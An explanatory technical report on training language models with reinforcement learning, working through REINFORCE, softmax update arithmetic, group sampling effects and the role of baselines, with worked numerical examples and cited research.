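# Training language models by reinforcing high-reward outputs and suppressing low-reward ones

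## What does training on rewards involve?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does. A language model generates several responses to a prompt, a scorer gives each response a number (the reward), and an optimisation program changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable and low-scoring ones less. Developers do this late in training, after the model has learned to predict the next word across an enormous body of text (pretraining) and, usually, has been trained on example answers.

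### How a model generates a response

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025), an introduction for beginners, uses a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Given some text, the network computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can take any value, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If there were only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials would be about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities would be roughly 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding the same amount to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between the logits.

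A sampling program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit. The whole text generated for one prompt is the response, which researchers also call an output, completion, rollout or trajectory. Because each token is drawn at random, one prompt can lead to many different responses, and the model implicitly gives each of them a probability. Researchers call the model a "policy" when they treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

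To find the probability of a whole response, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the prompt and the tokens before it. A three-token response whose tokens had probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.18. For longer texts the product becomes absurdly small. Patel's example is a nine-word sentence under a model that finds all 32,000 tokens equally likely at every step, which gives about 2.84 × 10⁻⁴¹. Logarithms make this manageable, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

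log P(response) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + … + log P(last token)

Each of the nine tokens in Patel's sentence contributes −10.37, for a total of about −93. This total is the response's log-probability, which training pushes up or down.

### Training by imitation

A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may not answer a question. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training that follows pretraining, Lambert (2026) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", to which such a model may respond with a list of similar questions about other countries. The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning. People or another model supply prompts and the desired responses, and the optimiser raises the log-probability of every token in those responses.

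This is imitation, and it doesn't score the model's own attempts. Other responses do lose probability, because probabilities must add up to one. But the training objective has no term that distinguishes a nearly correct answer from nonsense, since neither is the target text.

Rejection sampling is a step towards reinforcement learning. The model generates a batch of responses to each prompt, a person or a program ranks them, and the developer discards all but the best and fine-tunes the model on those. The model therefore learns from its own text, selected by score. But Patel lists "No Learning from Mistakes" among the method's weaknesses, because training doesn't penalise an error that keeps appearing in the discarded responses.

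Reinforcement learning makes use of the discarded responses. Patel presents it as a small step from supervised training, which applies the supervised objective to the model's own responses and multiplies each response's term by its reward, which may be negative. If every reward equals one, the model learns to imitate whatever text is in the batch. If the rewards differ, some responses affect the parameters more than others, and a response with a negative reward pushes them in the opposite direction.

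### The loop and its scorers

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training as a loop. The model generates responses to a prompt, each response receives a single quality score, and an update to the model's parameters encourages the higher-scoring ones. The updated model then generates the next responses. This kind of training is on-policy, meaning that the responses come from the current model rather than from an older or different one.

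The score normally covers the response as a whole, so a thousand tokens of reasoning may receive a single 1 or a single 0. The scorer can be anything that returns a number, such as a person or a test program. As Clay and colleagues note, the reward need not be differentiable, because training requires calculating how the model's probabilities depend on its parameters, but not how the scorer arrived at the score.

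Lambert writes that supervised fine-tuning usually passes over its data once or twice, while reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can make hundreds or thousands of passes over the same few prompts. The model generates new responses on each pass and trains on those instead of a fixed text.

Most rewards come from one of two kinds of scorer. For qualities that no one can write a test for, such as whether an explanation is clear, developers train a reward model. People compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, then learns to give the chosen response the higher score. In the standard version, the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person would prefer the first response, so a single score means nothing by itself. A difference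 of 0 means a 50% chance, 1 means about 73%, and 3 means about 95%. OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT, whose training method ChatGPT largely followed, used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The alternative is a verifier, a program that checks the response. In one of Lambert's examples, the model must add up all primes below 20. The verifier extracts the final answer, compares it with 77, and returns 1 if they match. For a programming task, it runs the model's code against tests and typically returns 1 only if every test passes, though some developers give partial credit. Lambert and colleagues coined the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) in their 2024 work on the Tülu 3 models.

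Neither scorer measures exactly what its designers care about. A reward model is a learned approximation of human choices, and Lambert considers some over-optimisation against it unavoidable, meaning that past a certain point, higher scores no longer go with better responses. Verifiers are harder to exploit in mathematics and code, but one that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a response that reached the correct answer, 77, by faulty arithmetic.

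### The rule and where it came from

For each sampled response, training adjusts the model's parameters to make the response more probable if its reward was good and less probable if its reward was bad. The better or worse the reward, the larger the adjustment. Reinforcing a response means raising its probability through such an update, and suppressing a response means lowering its probability. Lambert describes the update as a multiplication, in which a positive number makes an action more likely and a negative number makes it less likely. Rewards are good or bad relative to a baseline, and the choice of baseline matters a great deal.

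The idea of strengthening or weakening a behavior in proportion to its reward is much older than language models. Thorndike (1911) formulated the law of effect in *Animal Intelligence*. Under this law, when satisfaction follows a response to a situation, the connection between the situation and the response grows stronger, and the response becomes more likely to recur. When discomfort follows, the connection weakens. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change.

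Thorndike also argued that a cat should quickly learn to escape if its box opens one second after it turns a button, but would almost certainly never form the habit if it had to wait five hundred seconds. Language-model training has a similar delay, since the reward arrives only after the last token. Psychologists are still studying the law of effect. *Variability, stability, and the law of effect* (2026) treats the law as foundational but separates two effects that it tends to combine: rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent, and it may also become less varied. The evidence for the second effect in animals is mixed.

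The algorithm comes from *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992). Williams considered neural networks whose units produce their outputs partly at random. After each trial, the environment sends every unit the same number, the reward. Each unit then changes its weights by the product of a learning rate, the reward minus a baseline, and a term for the direction that would have made its actual output more probable. Williams named the method REINFORCE, an acronym built from these factors, and proved that the average update lies in a direction that increases expected reward, though an update computed from a handful of responses may not.

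Williams also gave a version for tasks with many steps and one reward at the end. If each step is a token, this is close to what developers run today. The dominant algorithms today, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), keep the core of REINFORCE. They differ from it mainly in how they estimate whether a response was better than expected and in how they keep a single update from changing the model too much.

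### Four quantities for following a training run

The pass rate is the probability that one sampled response to a prompt is correct. If 4 of 16 responses are correct, the estimated pass rate is 25%. To choose prompts, developers often measure the pass rate before training. According to Lambert, many teams have kept only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time, because when the responses are all correct or all incorrect, the model has no contrast between them to learn from.

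Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. For a single prompt with pass rate p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so a pass rate of 10% gives a pass@10 of about 65%. Over several prompts, average pass rate and pass@k can rank models differently. For example, on a two-problem test, a model that always solves the first problem and never the second has an average pass rate and a pass@10 of 50%. A model that solves each problem 30% of the time has a lower average pass rate, 30%, but a higher pass@10, about 97%.

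Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is calculated as −Σ p log p, summed over the options. Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 2 bits, while one token at 97% and three at 1% each have about 0.24 bits. Low entropy means the model produces much the same thing every time. Clay and colleagues track entropy to compare how pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each affect a model's certainty.

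The KL penalty discourages the model from moving far from a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning began. It is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average difference between the log-probabilities that the current model and the reference model give to responses sampled from the current model. If the reference model splits evenly between two responses and training moves the split to 90–10, the divergence is about 0.37 in natural-log units. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, this reduces the reward by about 0.04. The penalty is largest when the model gives high probability to text that the reference model found very unlikely, so it helps discourage gibberish that a reward model happens to score highly. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty as their runs grew longer and their rewards became harder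 to exploit.

### Where developers use it now

In August 2026, Clay and colleagues called reinforcement learning a dominant framework for training models after pretraining. Its share of training compute has risen quickly. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, popularised verifiable rewards in January 2025. Lambert reports that its reinforcement learning took about 147,000 GPU-hours, around 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. By 2026, a single experimental run in research on scaling up reinforcement learning could take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours.

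Developers have also changed how they fit reinforcement learning into training. In several 2026 recipes, they first train specialist models, each with extensive reinforcement learning in its own domain, and then train a single student model on its own responses with the specialists as teachers. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten each for DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra. The student therefore gets some of the effects of reward training indirectly, through the specialists. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude have not published their full recipes, so most of the detailed public evidence about training on rewards comes from open-weight models and smaller experiments, and it may not carry over exactly to the largest systems.

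The training rule only specifies how to change a model's parameters, given some responses and their numerical rewards. Thorndike's theory was similarly simple. As the psychologist Eliot Hearst describes it, rewards and punishments automatically stamped connections in or out, and the animal did not come to "expect" anything. Whether a language model gains new abilities, or something like an interest in reward, depends on the effects of changing its parameters, which the rule does not specify. The rest of this report examines those effects.

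## What does one update do to the probability of each response?

Suppose a model can give only four responses to a prompt: A with probability 0.50, B with 0.30, C with 0.15 and D with 0.05. B and D are correct, so a verifier gives them a reward of 1, while A and C get 0. The expected reward, meaning the average over many samples, is 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35, which is also the pass rate because rewards are only 1 or 0.

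On average, an update here makes B and D more probable and A and C less, as one would expect, at least at first. But an update from a single sampled response can make a wrong answer more probable and a correct one less, as a short calculation by hand shows.

### From expected reward to an update

To raise the expected reward, an optimiser needs its gradient, which lists, for each model parameter, how fast the expected reward would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Unless the gradient is zero, a small enough step along it raises the expected reward.

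The expected reward is the sum, over all possible responses y, of P(y) × reward(y). The rewards are fixed numbers, so only the probabilities depend on the parameters:

gradient of expected reward = Σ reward(y) × gradient of P(y)

With four responses, we can compute this sum directly. But a real language model has too many possible responses to list, so we have to estimate the sum from samples. An average over samples weights each term by its response's probability, but this sum has no such weights.

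A rule from calculus supplies them. The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the quantity inside it, divided by that quantity. Rearranged, this says:

gradient of P(y) = P(y) × gradient of log P(y)

Substituting it into the sum gives:

gradient of expected reward = Σ P(y) × reward(y) × gradient of log P(y)

Each term is now multiplied by the probability that the model produces y, so the sum is the average of reward × gradient of log P(y) over the model's own responses. A developer can estimate this average by sampling some responses and taking the mean of the product across them. Lambert calls the substitution the log-derivative trick, and the result is REINFORCE without a baseline.

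The logarithm also corrects for how often each response is sampled. D appears about once in twenty samples, but the gradient of its log-probability is twenty times the gradient of its probability, so the update is correspondingly larger when D does appear.

A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so its gradient is the sum of their gradients. Lambert derives this for a more general case, in which an environment reacts between the model's actions. The environment's probabilities do not depend on the model's parameters, so they drop out of the gradient.

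Subtracting the same constant, called a baseline, from every reward doesn't change the average update. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero, and the baseline term is the constant times zero. If we use the expected reward, 0.35, as the baseline, the advantage (reward minus baseline) is 0.65 for the two correct responses and −0.35 for the two wrong ones.

All of this assumes that the responses come from the current model. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses methods that deliberately break this assumption. On hard problems a model may produce no correct responses, so some developers add hints or the beginning of a solution to the prompt. The hinted responses follow a different distribution, so averaging over them generally no longer gives the gradient of the original expected reward. Reweighting the responses can correct for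 this, but many methods do so only partly or not at all.

### What happens after a single sample

The simplest model that the rule can train is a table with one adjustable logit for each response. Under the softmax, the log-probability of the sampled response y is its logit minus the logarithm of the sum of all four exponentials. A small increase in the logit of response j raises the first term by the same amount if j is y, and otherwise leaves it alone. It raises the second term by p_j times that amount. This gives the update:

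change in logit j = step size × advantage × (1[j=y] − p_j)

Here 1[j=y] is 1 if j is the sampled response and 0 otherwise. In *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Li (2025) derives the same rule and points out that the changes always sum to zero. If the model samples B, with advantage 0.65 and a step size of 1, B's logit rises by 0.65 × 0.70 = 0.455. The logits of A, C and D fall by 0.325, 0.0975 and 0.0325, in proportion to their probabilities before the update.

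A falling logit does not always mean a falling probability, because probabilities depend on the differences between logits. What matters is whether a response's logit changes by more or less than the average, where the average weights each response by its probability. To first order, meaning for small steps, the change in log p_j equals the change in logit j minus this average. The average comes to step size × advantage × (p_y − S), where S is the sum of the squared probabilities. Subtracting it gives:

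change in log p_j ≈ step size × advantage × (1[j=y] − p_j − p_y + S)

S is the chance that two independent samples are the same response. In the example it is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.0225 + 0.0025 = 0.365.

For the sampled response, the bracket is never negative, so a small step always moves its probability in the direction of its advantage. For an unsampled response, the sign depends on whether its probability is above or below S − p_y. If it is above, the response moves against the sampled one, falling when the update reinforces the sampled response and rising when the update suppresses it. If it is below, the two move in the same direction. In *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) call S − p_y the "watershed". They obtain the same formula for on-policy distillation, in which a student model generates text and the advantage of each token depends on the probability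 a teacher model assigns to it.

The most probable response becomes more probable whenever an update suppresses a different response, at least for small steps, because its probability is always above the watershed, S − p_y. S is an average of the probabilities, weighted by the probabilities themselves, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, and S − p_y is smaller than S.

This table gives the exact results for a step size of 1. Every row starts from the same four probabilities. The last row applies the average of the four possible logit changes, weighted by the probability of sampling each response.

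| Update | A (wrong) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | D (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| Model samples A, advantage −0.35 | 0.436 | 0.346 | 0.164 | 0.053 |
| Model samples B, advantage 0.65 | 0.355 | 0.464 | 0.134 | 0.048 |
| Model samples C, advantage −0.35 | 0.546 | 0.305 | 0.102 | 0.047 |
| Model samples D, advantage 0.65 | 0.432 | 0.295 | 0.163 | 0.111 |
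| Expected update | 0.429 | 0.373 | 0.145 | 0.053 |

In every row for a single sample, the probability of the sampled response moves in the intended direction, but that of at least one other response moves in the wrong direction. For example, reinforcing D raises the probability of the wrong answer C from 0.150 to 0.163. Most of the probability D gains comes from A, whose logit falls the furthest, while C's logit falls by less than the average.

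A step size of 1 is large enough to reverse small effects. When the model samples B, the first-order formula predicts that any other response with a probability below 0.365 − 0.30 = 0.065 will rise along with B. D is just below this threshold, so it should rise slightly. It does with a step size of 0.1, but with a step size of 1 it falls to 0.048.

### Why the common correct answer pulls ahead

Averaged over the responses the model might sample, the change in logit j is the product of the step size, the probability p_j of response j, and that response's advantage. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) proves this by showing that the terms that push every logit in proportion to its probability cancel out, because the average advantage is zero.

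For the four responses, the expected logit changes are:

- A: 0.50 × −0.35 = −0.175
- B: 0.30 × 0.65 = 0.195
- C: 0.15 × −0.35 = −0.0525
- D: 0.05 × 0.65 = 0.0325

After the update, the probabilities of A, B, C and D are 0.429, 0.373, 0.145 and 0.053, and the expected reward has risen from 0.35 to about 0.43. B and D have the same reward and advantage, but B's probability grows by 24% and D's by only 6%, so B goes from being six times as probable as D to about seven times.

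Li writes that rarely chosen options get proportionally larger updates, while Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, write that low-probability correct responses get small and infrequent ones. These claims are compatible because they refer to different quantities. Li describes the logit change once the model has sampled a response. That change contains the factor 1 − p_y. If the model samples D, D's probability more than doubles, from 0.050 to 0.111. Nguyen and colleagues describe the expected change, which also includes the one-in-twenty chance of sampling D.

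Repeating the expected update makes the effect clearer. D's probability peaks at about 0.054 after two steps. After four steps the probabilities are 0.220, 0.627, 0.104 and 0.050, and D's is very slightly below where it started, although the expected reward has nearly doubled to 0.68. Each step uses the exact expected update, so sampling noise can't explain the drop. D's probability falls because its logit doesn't keep up with the average, which B pulls up as it grows.

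The expected reward doesn't depend on how the model divides its probability between B and D. A model that always gives B gets the maximum expected reward of 1, and so does one that gives B and D equally often. Maximizing expected reward therefore doesn't require preserving D, and which correct answer comes to dominate depends largely on which was more common at the start.

By contrast, if a developer fine-tunes the same model to imitate B and D, with equal weight, the logit of each answer changes by the step size times 1 − 2p. At a step size of 1, B's logit rises by 0.40 and D's by 0.90, so the rarer answer begins to catch up. Nguyen and colleagues compare imitation with REINFORCE in a small softmax model and conclude that imitation tends to raise the less probable of two correct options, while REINFORCE concentrates on the more probable one.

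A rare response can fall behind even if it is better. If B's reward is 0.6 and D's is still 1, the expected reward is 0.23, and the expected logit changes are 0.111 for B and 0.0385 for D. B's logit still grows faster, though its advantage is less than half of D's. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes a toy setting with this pattern, in which training reinforces probable but suboptimal options and misses better ones that start out rare. D can still overtake B if the model continues to sample D. As A and C disappear, the average reward climbs above 0.6 and B's advantage turns negative.

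Very probable responses also change slowly, for a different reason. Zhang and colleagues show that for a sampled option with probability p, the first-order change in probability lies between p(1 − p)² and twice that amount, multiplied by the step size and the size of the advantage. Both limits approach zero as p nears 0 or 1, and are largest when p is one third. RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) work out two cases in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*. The change is roughly 0.0001 times the step size and advantage when the model gives an option a probability of 99%, and 0.25 times when it is split evenly between two options. One update can therefore change the probabilities a lot when the model is split between options, but very little when it strongly favors one, even if that option is wrong.

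### Where the probability goes after a penalty

In the row where the model samples C, the response is wrong and its advantage is −0.35, so the update lowers its probability from 0.150 to 0.102. But the update contains no information about which of the other responses is correct. It raises their logits in proportion to their existing probabilities, by 0.175 for A, 0.105 for B and 0.0175 for D.

A, which is also wrong, gains the most probability, rising from 0.500 to 0.546, while B gains only 0.005. A therefore receives about nine tenths of all the probability gained. D's logit rises by less than the average, so its probability falls to 0.047. The expected reward barely changes, at 0.352.

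RRV and colleagues prove more generally that when a model has several likely next tokens, penalising one of them moves probability mainly to the others. They consider this useful because the other likely tokens may be sensible ways to continue a solution. Nguyen and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from much the same arithmetic. They argue that when the correct answer is rare, a penalty strengthens the model's most probable response whether or not it is correct. Each conclusion is right for its own case, because the effect of the shift depends on whether the model's likely outputs are good.

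Suppressing a wrong answer can lower the expected reward if another wrong answer is much more likely than the correct ones. Suppose B and D are correct and earn a reward of 1, while A and C are wrong and earn 0. If the probabilities are 0.80 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.05 each for C and D, the expected reward is 0.15. The model samples C, which has an advantage of −0.15. After a step of size 1, A rises to 0.822 while B and D both fall, so the expected reward drops to 0.138.

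This is consistent with Williams's proof, which concerns the average update. In the table model, the first-order change in expected reward under the expected update is the sum of the squared logit changes divided by the step size, which cannot be negative. In the original example, it is 0.072, close to the actual gain of 0.076. The proof guarantees that the average update won't lower expected reward if the step is small enough, but it doesn't guarantee that each correct response becomes more probable.

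Sampling more responses per prompt brings the update closer to its average. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a closely related update and divides the change in the total probability of correct options into parts. The parts that come from sampled options, correct or incorrect, never reduce that total. The part that comes from unsampled options can raise or lower it, and shrinks as the number of samples grows. For example, when penalties outweigh rewards in a batch, the probability of unsampled options rises, which lowers the total if most of the unsampled probability is on a few wrong options.

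### Responses that the model never samples

About 95% of D's expected logit change of 0.0325 comes from the one case in twenty in which the model samples D. The rest is the net effect of updates on the other three responses. If the model never samples D, D gets no direct reinforcement, and its probability depends on the updates on the other responses.

Developers usually sample a group of responses to each prompt, and a rare answer is easily absent from the group. In eight samples, the chance of never seeing D is 0.95⁸, or 66%. If the eight rewards are all the same, a method that compares them with each other makes no update, and D is safe for the moment. The risky case is a group with both correct and wrong responses but no D. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, derive the probability of this case for a group of N samples:

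(1 − d)ᴺ − (c − d)ᴺ − (1 − c)ᴺ

Here c is the total probability of correct responses and d is the probability of D, the rare correct response. With c = 0.35 and d = 0.05, the result is 39% for two samples, 63% for four, 63% for eight, 44% for sixteen and 19% for thirty-two. Small groups often contain only correct or only incorrect responses, and large groups usually contain D. The risk is therefore greatest at intermediate sizes, which developers often choose to save computation.

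Plyusov and colleagues tested this in a simulation with a softmax over 128,000 options, of which 10,000 were correct. The total probability of the correct options rose for every group size. They also measured how much of the starting correct probability belonged to options whose probability had not fallen. This share stayed high for small and very large groups but fell sharply for sizes in between. These intermediate sizes depend on the starting probabilities, so they can't be used to choose a group size for a language model.

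Liu and colleagues ran a similar simulation and found that, with very large groups, no correct option lost probability. They present this as evidence that enough sampling prevents such losses altogether. That seems too strong, because in the four-response example the exact expected update, which is equivalent to using an infinitely large group, still begins to lower D's probability at the third step. Nearly all the correct options in the simulation started out equally probable, so it left out the initial difference in probability that causes this loss. More sampling reduces the harm from missing a rare answer without removing the advantage that common answers have.

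Zhang and colleagues found a case in which the missing option was a single token. Their student model ended its responses with one special marker, and the teacher used another. Whenever the student produced its own marker, it received a heavy penalty because the teacher gave that marker a very low probability. The student almost never produced the teacher's marker, so training barely raised that marker's probability. Training therefore suppressed the student's way of stopping without teaching it another, and eventually 95% of its responses ran into the length limit, compared with 25% when the researchers treated the two markers as equivalent. The feedback came from a teacher instead of a reward, but the update has the same form.

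### What a real network adds

A language model computes the probabilities of all its responses from the same parameters, rather than from a separate logit for each response, so changing the parameters for one response changes the probabilities of others too. In the general first-order formula given by Nguyen and colleagues, training on response y changes the log-probability of another response by the step size, times the advantage of y, times the inner product of the two responses' log-probability gradients. The inner product measures how much the parameter changes that favour one response also favour the other.

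In the table model, this inner product is exactly 1[j=y] − p_j − p_y + S, so the earlier formula is a special case. In a network, it also depends on what the responses have in common. If B and D contain the same reasoning in slightly different words, reinforcing B may well raise D's probability, whereas in the table D's probability falls. If A follows B's reasoning but has a mistake in the last line, reinforcing B may raise A's probability too. The same inner product connects responses to different prompts, which is how training on one problem can affect another.

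These side effects can outweigh the direct effect. In the table, a small update always moves the sampled option in the direction of its advantage. Zhang and colleagues tested this in real models during distillation. When they updated a model on a single token position, the token's probability moved in the right direction nearly 100% of the time. When they updated it on many positions together, as in normal training, the figure fell to around 50%. The first-order formula still predicted the measured changes well once it included the effects of the other positions. In one set of 200 positions, a single heavily penalised end marker accounted for about 32% of the influence that positions had on each other.

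That figure may not apply to training on rewards, because neighbouring tokens in distillation often have advantages with opposite signs, while many reward methods give every token in a response the same advantage. But it shows that in a large batch, the sign of a token's own advantage can be a poor predictor of whether that token's probability rises or falls.

Developers also seldom take the plain gradient step that the example uses. RRV and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 32 prompts and made four updates from each batch, so from the second update on, the responses came from a slightly older version of the model. They used a learning rate of one millionth and the AdamW optimiser, which rescales each parameter's change according to the recent size of its gradients. They also capped how much changing a token's probability could improve the training objective. These choices all affect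 the size of the changes, and the rescaling can also alter their direction.

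## Compared with what is a reward high or low?

When a reward model scores four responses to a prompt −0.8, −0.6, −0.5 and −0.3, an update based on the raw rewards suppresses all of them, the worst one most strongly. Subtracting their average, −0.55, gives advantages of −0.25, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.25. The update now reinforces the responses that scored −0.5 and −0.3, even if both are poor. If all four responses were good, it would still suppress the ones that scored below average. Subtracting the average is nevertheless more sensible than using raw rewards, because a reward model's scores are meaningful only relative to each other.

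### The same average from different samples

As the previous section showed, subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the response whose reward it is subtracted from. Subtracting it does change the individual updates.

The four-response model from the previous section gives the wrong answers A and C with probabilities 0.50 and 0.15, and the correct answers B and D with probabilities 0.30 and 0.05. This table compares four baselines. The last column is the variance of a one-sample update, summed over the four logits, with a step size of 1.

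| Baseline | Advantage of a wrong answer | Advantage of a correct answer | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 1.44 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 0.35 | −0.35 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.27 |

The expected logit changes are the same in every row, but the model learns only from correct answers when the baseline is 0 and only from wrong ones when it is 1. With a baseline of −1, every update reinforces the sampled answer, twice as strongly if it is correct, but 65% of the time it is wrong. If the model samples the wrong answer A, one step raises A's probability from 0.50 to 0.67 and lowers the expected reward from 0.35 to 0.22.

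The textbook reason for using a baseline is to reduce variance. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for the baseline that minimizes variance, which is an average of the rewards weighted toward responses with larger gradients. In the example, this baseline is 0.46, because the correct answers are rarer on average and have larger gradients. The expected reward, 0.35, does nearly as well, with a variance of 0.093 against 0.085. The two baselines coincide if successes and failures have gradients of about the same size. Decugis and colleagues point out that the sizes often differ in language models, because wrong responses tend to be longer.

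How much the lower variance helps depends on the optimiser. *Zero Collapse* (2026) studies tasks in which the reward drops abruptly to zero when the policy crosses a threshold. Samples with zero reward have no effect on the update without a baseline, but with a positive baseline the update makes them less likely. With plain gradient steps and a small learning rate, the policy dropped out of the high-reward region much less often when a baseline was used. The baseline didn't prevent failures at a learning rate ten times higher, and it made much less difference with an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, as optimisers for language models usually do.

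### How a low baseline makes a policy commit

Baselines affect training in ways that variance doesn't fully explain. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) compares two baselines, one set one half above the minimum-variance baseline and the other one half below it. Both changes increase the variance by the same amount, so any difference between their results must have another cause.

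Chung and colleagues compared a lower and a higher baseline on a problem with three options, worth 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy started with a probability of less than 1% on the best option. With the lower baseline, policies soon chose a single option almost every time, which the researchers call committal behaviour, and some settled on the option worth 0.7. With the higher baseline, all fifteen runs ended at the best option, though they could take longer. A low baseline gives most sampled options a positive advantage, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat what it has just done, even if the reward was poor. A high baseline makes most advantages negative, which pushes the policy towards options it hasn't just tried.

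These experiments used natural policy gradient. For a softmax policy, it changes the sampled option's logit by the step size times the advantage, divided by the option's probability p. The ordinary update multiplies by 1 − p instead of dividing by p, so only the ordinary change shrinks towards zero as the option approaches certainty.

Consider a problem with two options, with rewards of 1 and 0, and a baseline of −1. Sampling the worse option gives an advantage of 0 − (−1) = 1, so each time the policy tries it, the policy becomes more likely to try it again. Chung and colleagues ran this example 100 times at each of three step sizes, with 200 steps per run. The policy settled on the worse option in 5%, 14% and 22% of runs, from the smallest step size to the largest. They also prove that with any fixed negative baseline, the policy has a positive probability of sampling the worse option forever.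 Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 solves the problem, because sampling either option then raises the probability of the better one.

With three options, even the minimum-variance baseline can fail. It may lie below the second-best reward, and then sampling the second-best option reinforces that option. Chung and colleagues construct a problem in which this baseline sometimes leads to the wrong option. In the same problem, a baseline between the best and second-best rewards has more variance but leads to the right option with probability 1. A developer generally doesn't know where to place such a baseline. But if a verifier returns only 1 or 0, the expected reward lies between those two values unless the model is always right or always wrong.

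Chung and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task with many steps. An agent moved through four rooms on a 10 × 10 grid, with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 in the rooms next to its starting point and a goal worth 1 in the furthest room. Low baselines made the agent's behaviour lose variety sooner, and with the lowest it got stuck on a route that reached no goal. The agent earned more reward with high baselines, although its policies didn't fully converge on the best route.

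### Which results hold for ordinary policy gradient

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, explain why the two methods differ. They consider a policy that, by bad luck, samples the same poor option at every step. Under the ordinary update, the chance of sampling anything else falls no faster than about 1/t after t steps. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the policy is certain to try something else eventually. Under natural policy gradient with positive rewards and no baseline, that chance falls exponentially. The chances over all steps then have a finite sum, so the policy can keep sampling the poor option forever.

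Sampling therefore reverses the ranking of the methods. With exact gradients, natural policy gradient approaches the best option exponentially fast, while the ordinary method approaches it only at a rate of 1/t. With sampled gradients, the ordinary method still converges to the best option in probability, but natural policy gradient has a positive chance of failing to do so. Mei and colleagues prove that, without outside information about which option is best, any method that converges faster than 1/t must sometimes end up at the wrong one.

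Subtracting the expected reward makes natural policy gradient reach the best option with probability 1. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei, Chung and colleagues, 2023) proves this using a simple inequality. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the policy gives an option probability p, the option's advantage can't exceed 1 − p. When a poor option is close to certain, the expected reward is close to that option's reward, so sampling it again changes the policy very little. The variance of the update is unbounded with or without this baseline, so lower variance can't explain the result.

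Ordinary policy gradient doesn't need a baseline for this guarantee. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) proved that it converges for sufficiently small constant learning rates, and *Small steps no more* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to every constant learning rate. Chung and colleagues' result that a policy can choose the worse option forever therefore applies to natural policy gradient, not to ordinary policy gradient. Their description of committal behaviour applies to both methods, because it depends only on the signs of the advantages. They found that ordinary policy gradient with a negative baseline could also stay near the worse option for a long time.

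Reaching the best option can take longer than anyone would train. *Small steps no more* includes simulations with four options and ten runs of a million steps at each learning rate. At learning rates of 1 and 10, every run came very close to the best option, but one run at 100 and three at 1,000 were still stuck at the end. Such delays can occur even with a good baseline. In a simulation in *The Role of Baselines*, natural policy gradient with the expected-reward baseline started with a probability of 88% on an option worth 0.95 and took about eight million steps to switch to one worth 0.97.

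These theorems also rest on assumptions that don't fit language models. They cover a single choice among options that each have their own logit, and *Small steps no more* assumes that no two options have the same average reward. A verifier gives every correct response a reward of 1, so ties are common. The paper conjectures that the result holds with ties but does not prove it. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the guarantee to options that share parameters through fixed features, but a neural network's features change as it trains.

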